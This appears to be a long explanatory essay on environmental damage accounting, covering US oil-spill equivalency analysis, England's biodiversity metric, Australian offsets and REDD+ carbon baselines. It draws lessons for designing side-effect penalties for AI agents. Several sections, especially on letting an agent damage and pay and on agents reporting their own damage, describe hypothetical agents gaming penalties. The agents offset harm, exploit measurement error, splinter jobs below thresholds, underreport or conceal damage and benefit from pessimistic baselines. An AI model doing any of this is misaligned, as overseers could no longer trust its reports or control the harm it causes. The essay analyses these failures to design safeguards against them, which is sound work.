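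Some members of the public thought the sum far too low. One calculated that a single cent for each of the five trillion young fish killed would come to $50 billion. The Deepwater Horizon Trustees answer in *Trustee Responses to Public Comments on the Draft PDARP/PEIS* that none of these critics gave a scientific or legal basis for a higher figure. When others asked for the present value of the payments, the trustees said that the governments had tested several assumptions without settling on an official figure, so outsiders can't easily check whether the public's discounted gains equal its losses.

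Equivalency analysis works more neatly in small cases. Tomasi describes how it determined all of the restoration after a Texaco pipeline spilled 6,561 barrels at Lake Barre, Louisiana, in 1997. The restoration involved 7.5 hectares of planting and 23.4 hectares of restored or enhanced marsh. Most cases settle, but federal courts have upheld the method in the few that went to judgment. In one of the first, treasure hunters had destroyed 1.6 acres of seagrass in Florida.

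### Disputes about the method

Many of the method's defenders, including DiPinto, work for trustees. Hampton and Zafonte write for California's oil-spill agency, which is also a trustee. Some of the criticisms come from liable companies, which have an interest in a smaller bill, or from their consultants. Other criticisms come from academic economists and the National Research Council, which advises the US government.

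One criticism is that a single measurement can't represent everything a habitat does. Grass shrimp may return to a marsh before its soil recovers, and Jones and DiPinto acknowledge that plant cover can look fully restored while nutrient cycling lags well behind. Forecasts of recovery can also be wrong. Researchers who checked 30 places where ships had damaged seagrass found it growing back much more slowly than the trustees' model had predicted.

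Jones and DiPinto reply that trustees have to balance accuracy against cost, and that a well-chosen measure can reflect many others. At Panther Creek in Idaho, where pollution from a copper mine had helped eliminate the salmon, the trustees measured recovery by the number of salmon returning to spawn. Salmon need clean water, and they bring nutrients upstream that feed other life in the creek, so their return is good evidence that much else has recovered. A designer of a side-effect penalty could look for other species that can't recover until most of the ecosystem has.

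Exchanging one habitat for another is harder to defend. The formula assumes that the public values a unit of service equally at both sites, and that the changes are too small to affect that value. NOAA's counterexample is that an extra pound of salmon is worth more when the catch has failed than when fish are plentiful. The value of a service also depends on location. A new marsh may be able to trap as much sediment as the old one, but this does little good if no sediment flows into it or there are no shellfish beds downstream to protect.

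Trustees sometimes accept one kind of habitat as compensation for a quite different one. At Lavaca Bay in Texas, they accepted new marsh for damaged sea floor, at a ratio based on expert opinion. Zafonte and Hampton defended the method in 2007, concluding that traditional equivalency gives an acceptable approximation of fair compensation across a reasonably wide range of preferences and ecological conditions. Their conclusion supports using the method for small losses of common habitats, but gives much less support for using it for irreplaceable ones.

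The discount rate is disputed partly because it affects how much companies owe for old pollution. Past losses accrue interest, like an unpaid debt. If a mine has kept one hectare bare for the past 40 years, and a replacement hectare will provide full services for the next 40, the company owes 1.03⁴⁰ ≈ 3.3 hectares at 3 per cent. At 1 per cent it owes 1.5, and at 7 per cent it owes 15. NOAA's *New Publication on Discounting in Natural Resource Damage Assessment* reports that liable companies have been pressing for a lower rate.

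They can point to the low interest rates of recent decades. A NOAA-funded paper presents this reasoning alongside the "coerced loan theory", which treats a polluter as having borrowed from the public without asking, so that the polluter should pay the interest a willing lender would charge, usually well above 3 per cent. Integral Consulting, a consultancy, rejects the theory in *Rethinking Discount Rates in Natural Resource Damage Assessment*, arguing that an idea from private lawsuits doesn't apply to these cases. Its staff members Tomasi, Bechard and Cooper (2025) argue in *Discounting in Damage Assessments for Ecological Injuries* that the standard way of discounting produces materially wrong damage figures.

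Baselines are open to dispute because nobody can observe what the place would have been like without the spill. Salmon in the region around Panther Creek had declined for several reasons, so the trustees had to estimate how many the creek would support without the mine's pollution, and they settled on about 200 returning adults a year. Fishing, invasive species and the loss of coastal land also harm the Gulf. BP's *Gulf of Mexico Environmental Recovery and Restoration* (2015) described the environment there as "rebounding", but a year later the trustees found damage to the whole ecosystem.

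The law deals with such disputes partly through the burden of proof. If trustees follow the official regulations, courts presume that their assessment is correct unless the company can show otherwise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (2013). The designer of an AI agent could likewise use an independent estimate of the baseline unless the agent's operators can show that it is wrong. The agent's own estimate would be a poor choice, since the agent gains whenever the baseline is set too low.

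### Charging an agent for the duration of a loss

A penalty based on hectare-years can distinguish a temporary loss from a permanent one. Suppose one route for the footpath strips half a hectare that will recover over ten years, and another puts a fifth of a hectare under tarmac for good. Measured by area, the tarmac does less than half the damage. At 3 per cent, though, its loss is

0.2 × (1 + 1/1.03 + 1/1.03² + …) ≈ 6.9 hectare-years

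compared with 2.5 for the other route, so the agent would avoid the tarmac. The deviation measure would be

d = Σₜ max(bₜ − sₜ, 0)/(1 + r)ᵗ

where sₜ is the meadow's actual condition in year t and bₜ is its condition in the baseline, both in hectares of full services.

This measure also gives the agent a reason to repair its own damage, since replanting the bare half hectare shortens the loss. A penalty with the stepwise baseline gives no such reason. Because the measure counts only losses, it doesn't encourage offsetting.

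The agent finishes in a few weeks but the meadow takes ten years to recover, so someone has to forecast the recovery. The seagrass study shows that even forecasters with no reward at stake can be too optimistic. If the agent made the forecast, it could reduce its penalty by predicting that the orchids would soon be back. An ecologist's forecast would be safer, especially if later surveys of the same meadow were used to correct the forecasts for the next agent.

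The discount rate also affects an agent differently from the owner of an old mine. An agent choosing its next action has no past losses to make up for, so a higher rate only makes lasting harm count for less. The permanent loss of a hectare comes to 101 hectare-years at 1 per cent, 34 at 3 per cent and 15 at 7 per cent. Delayed harm also counts for less. If the agent lays a culvert that will collapse and flood the meadow in 50 years, a 3 per cent rate reduces the damage to 23 per cent of its full amount.

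A designer could instead weight every year equally up to a fixed limit, perhaps 100 years, but harm beyond the limit would then not count. Reinforcement learning usually also discounts future rewards, so if the agent receives the penalty year by year, the harm is discounted twice. It is simpler to add up the whole forecast loss and subtract it from the agent's reward when the agent does the damage.

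### Letting an agent damage and pay

Since the formula calculates how much restoration makes up for a loss, a designer might let the agent cancel its penalty by doing that restoration. In the original footpath example, the quick route scored 90 and destroyed 0.5 hectares, while the longer one scored 84 and destroyed 0.05. Suppose the damage on both routes recovers over ten years, and the agent can improve the 0.16 hectares of drained field in one day, which lowers its score by one point. The quick route then scores 89 after compensation and the longer one about 83.9, so the agent still takes the quick route and destroys half a hectare.

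With no credit for restoration elsewhere, the quick route counts as 2.52 hectare-years of loss and the longer one as 0.25. The longer route then scores higher when the penalty weight β is above about 2.6 points per hectare-year.

An agent that chooses both what to destroy and how to make up for it could search for the pair of sites where the measure most overstates the gain relative to the loss, as would be expected from Goodhart's law. This is a reason to doubt the first result, though some people would accept it because the formula values the improved field as highly as the lost meadow. A company that spills oil by accident doesn't choose where it lands, and the trustees decide which restoration projects are acceptable, so any error in the measure is as likely to hurt the company as to help it.

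The timing also favours the agent. The meadow's loss is certain and immediate, but the gain in the field is a forecast that may be wrong. By the time anyone discovers that the ditches have leaked or the orchids never arrived, the agent will have finished its task and received its reward.

US law doesn't rely on compensation alone to prevent spills. Natural resource damages apply to releases that nobody permitted, as Tomasi and colleagues point out, so paying them doesn't buy permission in advance. The Deepwater Horizon Trustees also list "sufficient punishment and deterrence" among the aims of BP's payments, alongside restoration. (England has a separate system for planned damage, under which developers arrange replacement habitat before they build.)

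It is better to penalize an agent for all the damage it does, foreseen or not, than to copy the fine by adding a fixed penalty for damage the agent foresaw and didn't report to a person first. The added penalty would reward the agent for not looking ahead. Only repairs to the place the agent harmed should reduce its penalty. The measure d already works this way, because replanting the meadow raises sₜ and improving another field does not. If people also want the drained field restored, they can give the agent that job separately, without letting it offset the damage to the meadow.

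## England's biodiversity metric: habitat units that developers must replace

Under England's biodiversity net gain system, developers must work out before they build how much habitat they have to replace, whereas a company that spills oil learns what it owes after the damage. Since February 2024, most new developments have had to raise the total value of habitats at least 10 per cent above its level before development, counting any replacement habitat elsewhere, and keep the gain for at least 30 years. The developer usually hires the ecologist whose survey determines how much habitat is required. An AI agent that reported its own side effects would have a similar influence over its penalty.

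### Counting habitat in units

The official formula, known as the metric, scores each patch of habitat in biodiversity units:

units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

Distinctiveness depends on the type of habitat, including how rare it is and how many species it supports. Condition is how close the patch is to the best state for its type. An ecologist judges this from a checklist. Strategic significance is a bonus for new or improved habitat in a place where a local nature plan calls for it. New habitat scores less than existing habitat because it may fail, takes years to mature and may be far from the damage.

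The table gives the main values from *The Statutory Biodiversity Metric User Guide* (2024), which the environment department, Defra, last updated in June 2026. The discount for time comes from *An influential biodiversity market may not direct investment toward habitats* by Miles, Duffus and colleagues.

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | 0 (very low), 2 (low), 4 (medium), 6 (high) or 8 (very high) |
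| Condition | 1 (poor), 2 (moderate) or 3 (good), with 1.5 and 2.5 for cases in between |
| Strategic significance | 1, or 1.15 if new habitat fits a published local plan |
| Difficulty of creating the habitat | Differs by habitat type |
| Time to mature | 3.5 per cent less for each year |
| Distance from the damage | 1 nearby, 0.75 in a neighbouring area, 0.5 further away |

Suppose the half hectare of wet meadow that the footpath works destroy is grassland of high distinctiveness. If the ecologist judges its condition to be good, it scores

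0.5 × 6 × 3 × 1 = 9 units

If the ecologist judges the habitat's condition to be moderate, the habitat scores 6 units. With the extra 10 per cent, the builder then has to supply 6.6 units instead of 9.9, so a difference of one grade reduces the number of units required by a third.

These figures assume that the planning boundary runs tightly around the works. If it included all 10 hectares of the meadow, the starting score would be 180 units and the target 198. The undamaged 9.5 hectares would supply 171 units, and the builder would have to provide the other 27.

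Developers must replace habitat of high distinctiveness with the same type, as Defra's *The statutory biodiversity metric* (2024) explains. Suppose the builder creates the grassland on a nearby arable field worth 2 units a hectare. A hectare of the new grassland in good condition would be worth 18 units. If it takes ten years to mature, the discount for time reduces this to about 12.6 units, and a discount of one half for difficulty would reduce it further to 6.3. Subtracting the 2 units for the arable land leaves a gain of 4.3 units a hectare. The builder therefore needs 2.3 hectares if the ecologist judged the lost meadow to be in good condition, and 1.5 hectares if in moderate condition.

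The formula for oil spills asked for only 0.16 hectares, partly because it gave credit for the meadow's own recovery. In England a developer can ignore temporary damage only if the habitat will return to its original type and condition within two years. (Major infrastructure projects get five years for habitats of low distinctiveness.)

Hedgerows and watercourses have their own units and their own 10 per cent targets, so extra meadow can't make up for a lost hedge. This partly protects against the eclipsing that affected Karr's fish index. The culvert that left the fish total unchanged would lower the watercourse score whatever happened to the fish, because a natural stream has a distinctiveness of at least 6 and a culvert only 2. Irreplaceable habitats such as ancient woodland are outside the calculation. A developer who would damage one must agree separate compensation with the planning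 authority, however many units the project creates elsewhere. A designer could likewise require an agent to ask a person before it touches anything irreplaceable.

### The rules in 2026

In 2026, the government changed the rules on who must comply several times. Defra's *Biodiversity Net Gain* (2026) lists four changes from 6 August. Sites of 0.2 hectares or less became exempt, as did temporary developments of up to five years, unless they harm priority habitat (types on an official conservation list). Other small developments may now use replacement habitat elsewhere without first trying to provide it on site. People building their own homes lost a separate exemption.

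The system has applied to major infrastructure projects since 2 November, according to Defra's *Biodiversity Net Gain for major infrastructure projects* (2026). Only the habitats that these projects affect count towards the target, so the builder of a large project avoids the problem of the 10-hectare boundary. The government also announced an exemption in the October Budget for housing on previously developed sites of up to 1.5 hectares, according to *UK Government weakens biodiversity rules in favour of developers* (2026) by the RSPB, a bird conservation charity that opposes the exemption.

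Defra's *Government response and summary of responses* (2026) estimates that the 0.2-hectare exemption for small sites will remove about half of the housing permissions previously covered, but will reduce the number of units developers compensate for by only about 12 per cent. Defra also plans to measure distance using 48 nature recovery areas instead of 337 council areas, which would let developers buy habitat further away without it counting for less. By late August it had not set a date for this change.

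### Honest mistakes

Grading a habitat's condition requires judgment, whereas anyone can check its area on a map. Salamanca Leon, Hallman and colleagues at Bangor University simulated errors in grading condition in *England’s statutory biodiversity metric offers lessons in ensuring metrics for nature markets*. They modelled 10,000 one-hectare patches, each surveyed twice, and varied how often the surveyor chose the wrong grade and whether the error was one grade or two. The average patch appeared to improve even when the true condition stayed the same.

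For example, suppose 100 patches are in good condition at both surveys, but each survey has an even chance of mistakenly grading a patch as moderate. About 25 patches will appear to rise from moderate to good, a gain of 50 per cent, and another 25 will appear to fall from good to moderate, a loss of 33 per cent. The other 50 will show no change, so the average change across all 100 patches is a gain of about 4 per cent. If the mistaken grade is poor instead of moderate, the apparent gains are 200 per cent and the losses 67 per cent, and the average gain is about 33 per cent.

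To find out how often surveyors make such mistakes, the researchers gave an online test to 155 ecologists who did this work or were likely to. Each ecologist saw photographs and videos of four habitats, each randomly shown in good or poor condition, and answered questions based on the official checklist. The researchers compared the answers with the judgment of an experienced ecologist, which other experts had checked.

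The ecologists usually recognized poor habitat but often rated good habitat too low. For one kind of grassland in good condition, only 8 per cent gave the expected answer to one of the questions. Even when the researchers accepted "moderate" as correct, the chance of a correct result for that grassland was 53 per cent, so nearly half the results were two grades too low. That error would reduce the number of habitat units a developer must replace by two-thirds.

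The researchers then reran the simulation with these error rates. Two kinds of grassland that stayed in good condition appeared to gain more than 10 per cent on average, enough to meet the legal requirement with no real improvement. Habitats that stayed in poor condition also appeared to improve, but by less than 10 per cent on average.

This bias depends on averaging the percentage change of each patch. If an analyst added up the units of all 100 patches in the simple case, the total would be the same in both surveys, because mistakes are equally common each time. A developer with a single patch has no other patches to offset an error, and the apparent percentage change could decide whether the project passes.

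Errors in the first survey are a separate problem, which adding up habitat units doesn't solve. A surveyor can rate good habitat too low but not too high, so developers who build on it will owe too little on average, even if everyone is honest.

The measured error rates may be too high, partly because photographs are a poor substitute for a site visit. Most of the "don't know" answers came from ecologists who said they needed better pictures or had to see the site. Experts also disagreed about the scrub chosen as an example of good condition, so the researchers accepted two grades for it. Training and experience made no detectable difference to the results, although many of the 21 people interviewed afterwards thought they mattered. Interviewees also described surveys that were rushed for lack of money or done in the wrong season, problems the online test couldn't measure.

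The June 2026 conference presentation *Condition Assessment Variability in England's Biodiversity Net Gain* draws on the same 155 ecologists and 21 interviews, so it doesn't independently confirm the results. In it, Salamanca Leon, Hallman and colleagues warn the European Union and others to test such metrics thoroughly before making them compulsory.

### What an accurate score leaves out

Even a correct grade is a poor measure of some wildlife. In 2024 Natalie Duffus and colleagues at Oxford found that scores based on area and condition were poor proxies for invertebrate diversity, according to Salamanca Leon and colleagues. Marshall and colleagues found that same year that the official metric tracked most measures of plant diversity but did not closely track birds or butterflies. A likely reason is that condition checks rely mostly on vegetation. If the footpath agent sprayed an insecticide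 that killed the meadow's insects but not its plants, that half hectare could still score 9 units. Duffus (2025), in *Biodiversity Net Gain (BNG) Policy Overview*, recommends monitoring species as well.

The metric also lets a small area of better habitat replace a large area of worse habitat. A hectare of poor grassland with low distinctiveness is worth 2 units. Suppose a developer builds on three-quarters of it and turns the rest into good habitat of medium distinctiveness, worth 12 units a hectare. If the discounts take away a quarter of that value, the remaining strip is worth

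0.25 × 12 × 0.75 = 2.25 units

This is a gain of 12.5 per cent, although most of the field is now under concrete. According to Duffus, this flexibility helps many larger developments meet their whole target on site. The result may be good for plants, but animals that need large open areas would lose most of their habitat.

Miles and colleagues examined which habitats the formula encourages people to create. They started with a hectare of cropland or poor grassland and calculated the value of turning it into each of 131 combinations of habitat and condition. Many of these changes scored lower than leaving the land as it was. New grassland and scrub produced a gain more often than new woodland and wetland. When the starting land was cropland, habitats of high or very high distinctiveness made up a smaller share of the changes that gained units than of those that lost them.

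The discounts for time and difficulty help explain this. They make it expensive to destroy a habitat that is hard to replace, and Miles and colleagues conclude that the metric deters such damage well. But the same discounts reduce the reward for creating those habitats. Miles and colleagues had no public data on prices or costs, so they could not calculate which projects would be most profitable. Duffus reports that the habitats people provide are also mostly fast-growing kinds such as grassland.

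A side-effect penalty could have the same problem if it used a forecast to decide how much credit an agent gets for repairs. The agent would sow quick grass over the damaged half hectare instead of restoring the orchids, because a slow and uncertain repair would earn less credit. It is better to discount the forecast when deciding whether the agent may do the damage, and to judge the repair by the meadow's later condition.

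### Ways to lower the debt without helping nature

The mistakes in the Bangor test happened without any reward for a low score. A developer has such a reward, and could exploit honest disagreement simply by asking several ecologists and submitting the lowest result. If each has a 40 per cent chance of judging a good meadow to be moderate or worse, the chance that at least one of three will do so is

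1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78

None of the three has lied, but the developer's choice has made an occasional mistake the usual result.

A landowner could also lower the score by damaging the site before the survey. If someone ploughed the half hectare of good meadow and replaced it with poor grassland of low distinctiveness, its score would fall from 9 units to 1. The builder would then owe 1.1 units instead of 9.9.

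Where an earlier baseline should apply to a site, Defra's user guide requires the assessor to score the habitat as it was before the damage, using old surveys, records and images. If there is no evidence of the habitat's former condition, the assessor should be cautious and assume a higher grade. The assessor must also enter the number of years between the loss and its replacement, which reduces the value of the new habitat. Someone who destroys a meadow and its records could therefore owe more than someone who left both alone, but only if somebody notices that the meadow was once there.

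Developers can also lower the debt by promising habitat that is unlikely to appear, because they get credit for the condition new habitat is predicted to reach, which may take decades. Defra requires evidence that the target condition is achievable, given factors such as the site's size and how people will use it. Developers must record new trees at their size when planted, so most count as small, and they can't claim units for later growth. They also can't claim a wildflower meadow in a private garden, because nobody can legally secure it for 30 years. In 2026 Defra rejected a proposal to relax this rule after respondents warned that the change would be hard to monitor and could overstate the gains.

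The rules are weaker once building has finished. Replacement habitat away from the development needs a legal agreement and an entry in a public register. On the development site, only "significant" gains need an agreement or an entry, and Duffus reports that monitoring there is often weaker. By June 2025 developers had bought less than 2 per cent of the land registered for replacement habitat, which means that much of the promised gain depends on the less supervised development sites. Habitat there could fail to appear without anyone noticing, but this evidence doesn't show how often that happens.

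There is more evidence of people trying to avoid the system altogether, although it is hard to interpret. Some respondents to the government's consultation said that developers were misusing the exemption for people building their own homes. They cited planning data showing that claims for the exemption almost doubled in the five months after net gain became compulsory. Some of the increase may have come from genuine self-builders who previously had no reason to say they were building their own homes. The government has since ended the exemption.

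The RSPB says that developers claimed exemptions in about 86 per cent of applications in the first year. More than half of all cases relied on a rule for developments with very little effect on habitat, which the RSPB says is open to wide abuse because developers declare the effect themselves. The official guidance, *Biodiversity net gain*, sets the limit for this exemption at 25 square metres of habitat or 5 metres of hedgerow or similar habitat. A high rate of claims doesn't prove abuse, since some projects, such as changing the use of a building, affect no habitat. But with so many claims, dishonesty about exemptions could matter more than errors in the unit scores.

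Thresholds also encourage people to divide projects. Respondents worried that developers would split large sites into applications for single houses. An agent could similarly divide half a hectare of ordinary grassland into three jobs of about 0.17 hectares, each below the 0.2-hectare limit. Defra's guide forbids the related trick of moving the planning boundary so that habitat due for improvement counts as off-site.

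The result can also depend on the version of the metric. Mark Ashdown, who writes about nature in Bristol, calculated the gain from creating meadows on eight sites in the city's parks and got results from under 1 per cent to nearly 61 per cent for the same work (*Apples and pears*, 2026). Official advice is to keep one version throughout a project and not to compare scores between versions. The current values are in a paper that Defra laid before Parliament, so an individual developer can't adjust them. An agent's designer should likewise fix the formula before the agent starts work.

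### Benefits so far

The system has also led developers to consider ecology earlier and more consistently, according to the *Biodiversity Net Gain (BNG) Evaluation Report* (2026). The consultancy Eunomia carried out the evaluation for Natural England, the government's nature adviser, using a survey, 14 focus groups and 30 interviews. The report found that the system was working, despite shortages of staff and experience. People involved thought the policy had improved both habitat protection and compensation for habitat loss, and most were optimistic that it would support local environmental priorities.

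This is good evidence about planning, since the people interviewed had seen it change, but much weaker evidence about wildlife. Developers had completed few projects under the compulsory rules, which made the effect difficult to assess, according to the evaluation. A score with many faults may still do some good if it leads people to compare routes before they choose one. For the footpath, an early estimate of 9 units for the quickest route and 0.9 for the longer one would favour the longer route, even if the surveyor had marked the whole meadow one grade too low.

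### When an agent reports its own damage

Honest mistakes are harder to separate from dishonest ones when the assessor is an agent that learns by trial and error than when it is a developer. Suppose the agent fills in the condition checklist itself and sometimes reads an unclear question generously. If generous readings lead to smaller penalties, training will make them more common, whether or not the agent has anything like an intention to deceive. The Bangor test suggests that there is plenty of room for generous readings, since trained people often disagreed about what they saw.

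The safest arrangement is for someone other than the agent to survey the meadow before the agent gets the task, and to store the results where the agent can't change them. If records are missing, the assessor should assume that the meadow was in good condition, as Defra's rule for damaged sites suggests. The agent then gains nothing by deleting photographs or disturbing the site before the survey.

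The same assessor should grade photographs from before and after the work without knowing which are which. A consistently harsh assessor would then mark down both sets, and much of the error would cancel out. This works better with detailed measurements than with three broad grades, because a site already in the lowest grade can decline further without its grade changing. Karr's fish scores have the same limitation. The designer should also fix the number of surveys in advance and average the results, so that nobody can repeat the survey until the result is favourable.

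The agent's penalty should depend on the units lost, with no exempt minimum and no pass mark. Losses from separate jobs on the same land should add up, so that dividing the work does not reduce the penalty. An agent may be the only one to notice a fuel leak in long grass, and it should not face a larger penalty for reporting the leak than for staying silent. The penalty should therefore be the same whether the agent or a later survey reveals the damage. Random checks could remove the incentive to hide damage if they are frequent enough and the penalty for a false report is large enough.

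Promised repairs need similar treatment. If the agent says it has replanted the half hectare, the designer can hold back part of its reward until a survey confirms that the plants have survived. If recovery takes too long, the designer can use an independent forecast instead, as in the penalty based on hectare-years.

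## Credits for losses that might never have happened

Developers in England earn credit by creating or improving habitat. Australian schemes also give credit for protecting existing habitat, on the assumption that some of it would otherwise disappear. This is called averted-loss credit, and its baseline is a forecast of decline. Nobody can check the forecast directly, because once the habitat is protected, nobody can observe what would have happened without protection. Forest projects that sell carbon credits rely on the same kind of forecast, and researchers have compared many of those forecasts with what happened in similar forests that had no project.

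### How a gloomier forecast earns more

The credit is the loss that people predicted minus the loss that occurs. Suppose a landowner protects 100 hectares of woodland for 20 years and none of it disappears. If the scheme assumes that 1 per cent of the remaining woodland would have gone each year, the credit is

100 × (1 − 0.99²⁰) ≈ 18 hectares

If it assumes 4 per cent, the credit is

100 × (1 − 0.96²⁰) ≈ 56 hectares

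The landowner does the same work in both cases. A developer who buys the credit might be allowed to clear an equal area elsewhere. If the true rate was 1 per cent, the higher assumption would then let the developer clear 56 hectares in exchange for saving 18.

Even if the forecast is correct, the region loses woodland. At 1 per cent, the developer clears 18 hectares and the region ends up with 18 hectares less than it started with. Officials still record no net loss, because they compare the result with the decline they had predicted. Maron, Bull and colleagues (2015), in *Locking in loss*, point out that such a trade is meant only to keep nature declining as predicted.

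Averted loss appeals in practice because it can make up for damage to habitats that people can't easily restore. It supplied 82 per cent of offsets in New South Wales over ten years (Gibbons, 2017, *Lessons from 10 years of biodiversity offsetting in New South Wales*).

Maron and colleagues compared the rates of loss assumed in offset policies across Australia with recent losses of woody vegetation. Every jurisdiction allowed averted-loss credit, but few stated their baseline, so the researchers had to infer it from how each jurisdiction calculated credit. The assumed losses ran as high as 4.2 per cent a year and averaged more than five times the recent rates. Some schemes counted the condition of the surviving vegetation as well as its area, but where the researchers could separate the two, the schemes had not assumed the rapid decline in condition that could have justified such high rates.

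Pannell Discussions' *Environmental offsets 5* (2025) warns that assuming an unrealistic rate of loss at the site a developer damages also does harm, because the assumption will become the reality. South Australia's scheme aims for gains 10 per cent larger than the damage. That margin would help if the forecast were accurate, but it is far too small to correct one that triples the credit.

Giving credit for preventing forecast losses can also give governments a reason to let nature decline. If a state enforces its laws against clearing, less woodland is at risk and protecting it earns less credit. *Perverse incentives risk undermining biodiversity offset policies* (Gordon, Bull and colleagues, 2015) identifies this incentive to entrench or worsen the background decline, along with a temptation to cut other conservation work. It adds that offsets may drive away volunteers and give the public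 false confidence. The paper argues that all this could happen even under soundly designed policies, but that argument doesn't show how often it does. Its main remedy is to tie the baseline to measured trends.

### The unobserved half of a carbon credit

Under REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation), a project protects a tropical forest and sells a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it keeps out of the air. The buyers are often companies that want to offset their own emissions. Verra, which has certified more of these projects than any other organization, stresses that it issues credits only after auditors have checked how much forest is left. But the number of credits also depends on how much forest would have been lost without the project, which auditors cannot observe.

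Under Verra's older rules, the developer chose a "reference area", measured past deforestation there and used a model to project it forward. This projection became the baseline, usually for ten years. Even an honest developer could set it too high. In the Brazilian Amazon, forest loss fell sharply between 2004 and 2012 as the government acted against clearing, so a baseline that continued the earlier trend gave projects credit for the government's success.

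To separate the two effects, researchers use a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of places without a project that together behaved like the project's forest before it began. Suppose a forest of 10,000 hectares was losing 1 per cent a year. Of two similar forests, one was losing 0.5 per cent and the other 2 per cent. Giving the first a weight of two-thirds and the second a weight of one-third reproduces the 1 per cent. The project then starts, and at the same time beef prices fall. The two control forests now lose 0.3 and 0.9 per cent, so the mixture loses

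⅔ × 0.3 + ⅓ × 0.9 = 0.5 per cent

If the project's own forest loses 0.4 per cent a year, the project has saved 10 hectares a year. It would claim 60 hectares a year if it used the old 1 per cent trend as its baseline.

*Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (West, Börner and colleagues, 2020) describes such controls for 12 projects, built from rural properties with similar access, terrain and past deforestation. The researchers tested the method on the years before each project, choosing the weights from the earlier years and checking them against the later ones. It worked reasonably well for ten of the 12. Four projects had consistently less deforestation than their controls. The researchers also ran the analysis on places with no project to see how large a gap could arise by chance, and only one project's gap was larger than those.

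For one project, in the Suruí indigenous territory, the baseline forecast less forest loss than occurred in the control. The project's developers had based the forecast on a model built with local participation instead of extending the historical trend. The project still failed to stop loggers and miners from invading, so a modest forecast does not guarantee that a project will succeed.

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. Of the 26 sites with usable controls, six showed some evidence of reduced deforestation. For the 18 projects with enough published data for a comparison, the projects' own forecasts implied up to 89 million credits by 2020. The researchers estimated that real reductions would support 5.5 million of these,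 or 6.2 per cent. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits from the same projects to offset their emissions.

### The objections from developers and certifiers

Verra called both studies "patently unreliable", objecting that the researchers had matched forests on simple physical features and ignored causes of clearing such as farming practices and access to markets. Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, found some poor matches in the second study. One project protected Congolese rainforest inside a logging concession, but three of its four control areas were savanna woodland and none was in a concession. When they applied stricter tests of how well the controls tracked the forests before the projects began, 24 of 30 failed at least one. Removing one step from the matching reversed the result for seven sites.

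Several of these critics worked for a forest-mapping company, and one sat on an advisory group for Verra's carbon standard, but the mismatches are easy to see in satellite images. The mismatches are a good reason to distrust the verdict on any single project.

Mitchard and colleagues also objected to the satellite data. If the satellite map detects a share R_d of real clearing and wrongly marks a share R_f of standing forest as cleared, then

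measured difference = true difference × (R_d − R_f)

A field study in dry African woodland implied values of 0.19 and 0.08, so a project that saved 100 hectares would appear to have saved 11. In wet tropical forest the values were 0.83 and 0.002, and the same saving would appear as 83 hectares. The error could therefore hide a successful project in Zambia, but it could not explain most of the gap in the Amazon.

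Another objection was that West and colleagues had compared real reductions with developers' early forecasts, even though projects usually issue fewer credits than they forecast. Correcting this and a second arithmetical error raised the share of real credits from 6.1 per cent in the published version to 9.8 per cent.

Later research avoided most of these problems. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects and used the reductions that projects had certified, not their early forecasts. Thirty-six projects had less deforestation than their controls, though the difference was statistically significant for only 12. Together, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. Without the nine projects that issued the most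 credits, the ratio was about 4. The synthesis is not fully independent of the earlier work, since it includes West's two studies and West is a co-author.

They also checked the complaint about satellites. Inside the project areas, a public map of tropical forests showed a median loss of 0.26 per cent a year, while the projects' own maps showed 0.17 per cent. They could not repeat the check in the reference areas because the projects had not reported deforestation there.

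The reference areas were a likely cause of the inflated claims. For one project in Peru, the protected forest took an average of 25.5 hours to reach, while the reference area next to it took 13.8. Loggers and farmers tend to clear the forest they can reach, so using the reference area overstated the danger to the protected forest. Across 17 projects, reference areas were easier to reach than project areas and had less forest to begin with. The forecasting models seem to have added at least as much error, although Swinfield and colleagues stress that it is very uncertain how much error came from each source. Developers could choose between several approved methods, and for most projects another method or setting would have given a more believable figure.

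Verra preferred a 2022 study, *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*, which found that 40 projects had cut deforestation by 47 per cent. The projects could still have been heavily over-credited, because little forest was being lost even without them. The project sites lost about 0.2 per cent a year and their controls about 0.4 per cent. On 100,000 hectares, that difference amounts to 200 hectares a year. A developer who had forecast a loss of 1 per cent a year would claim to have saved 800 hectares a year.

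The hardest objection to answer is that local people may know of threats missing from databases, such as a land ownership dispute. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, asked how strong such a hidden threat would have to be to justify the projects' claims. Of 23 projects, five had claimed no more than the researchers estimated. A hidden factor as influential as travel time, the strongest factor they could measure, would justify the claims of five more. One three times as influential would still leave six projects with inflated claims. Hidden threats may therefore justify some developers' claims, but they are unlikely to explain all the over-crediting.

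### New rules for the forecast

In November 2023 Verra released VM0048, a method under which developers no longer choose their own reference areas. Independent data providers predict the total deforestation in a country or state, map where it is most likely to happen, and assign each project a share. Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026) calls this total "one pie". Calyx, which rates carbon credits, estimates that 15 established Brazilian projects could issue about 40 per cent fewer credits on average under the new maps. Baselines now last six years instead of ten.

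Once the map for their area has been available for six months, projects have to adopt the method at their next audit. By spring 2026, maps covered nine jurisdictions, according to Verra's *REDD projects in many major geographies now able to move ahead*. Some developers had asked for an audit early enough to avoid the new maps for another round. Calyx expected none of four projects seeking audits in the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia to use the maps.

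The new baseline is still a forecast from past averages. Swinfield and colleagues warn that a government could join when it expects deforestation to fall anyway, or that landowners who expect the scheme could clear more forest before it starts. They recommend issuing credits against losses measured afterwards in matched forests. Verra already does something similar under a separate method for managed forests, and Verra (2025) announced that the first credits from that method had received an industry integrity label.

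### Who predicts the world without the agent

Outside a simulator, an AI agent's inaction baseline is also a forecast, and a pessimistic forecast can lower the agent's penalty. Suppose the wet meadow has 1,000 orchids and an independent ecologist expects 950 next year without the footpath. The longer route would leave 900 and the quick route 700, so a penalty on losses relative to the forecast would count 50 orchids for the longer route and 250 for the quick one. If the forecast without the footpath were 700, neither route would incur a penalty, and the agent would take the quick one.

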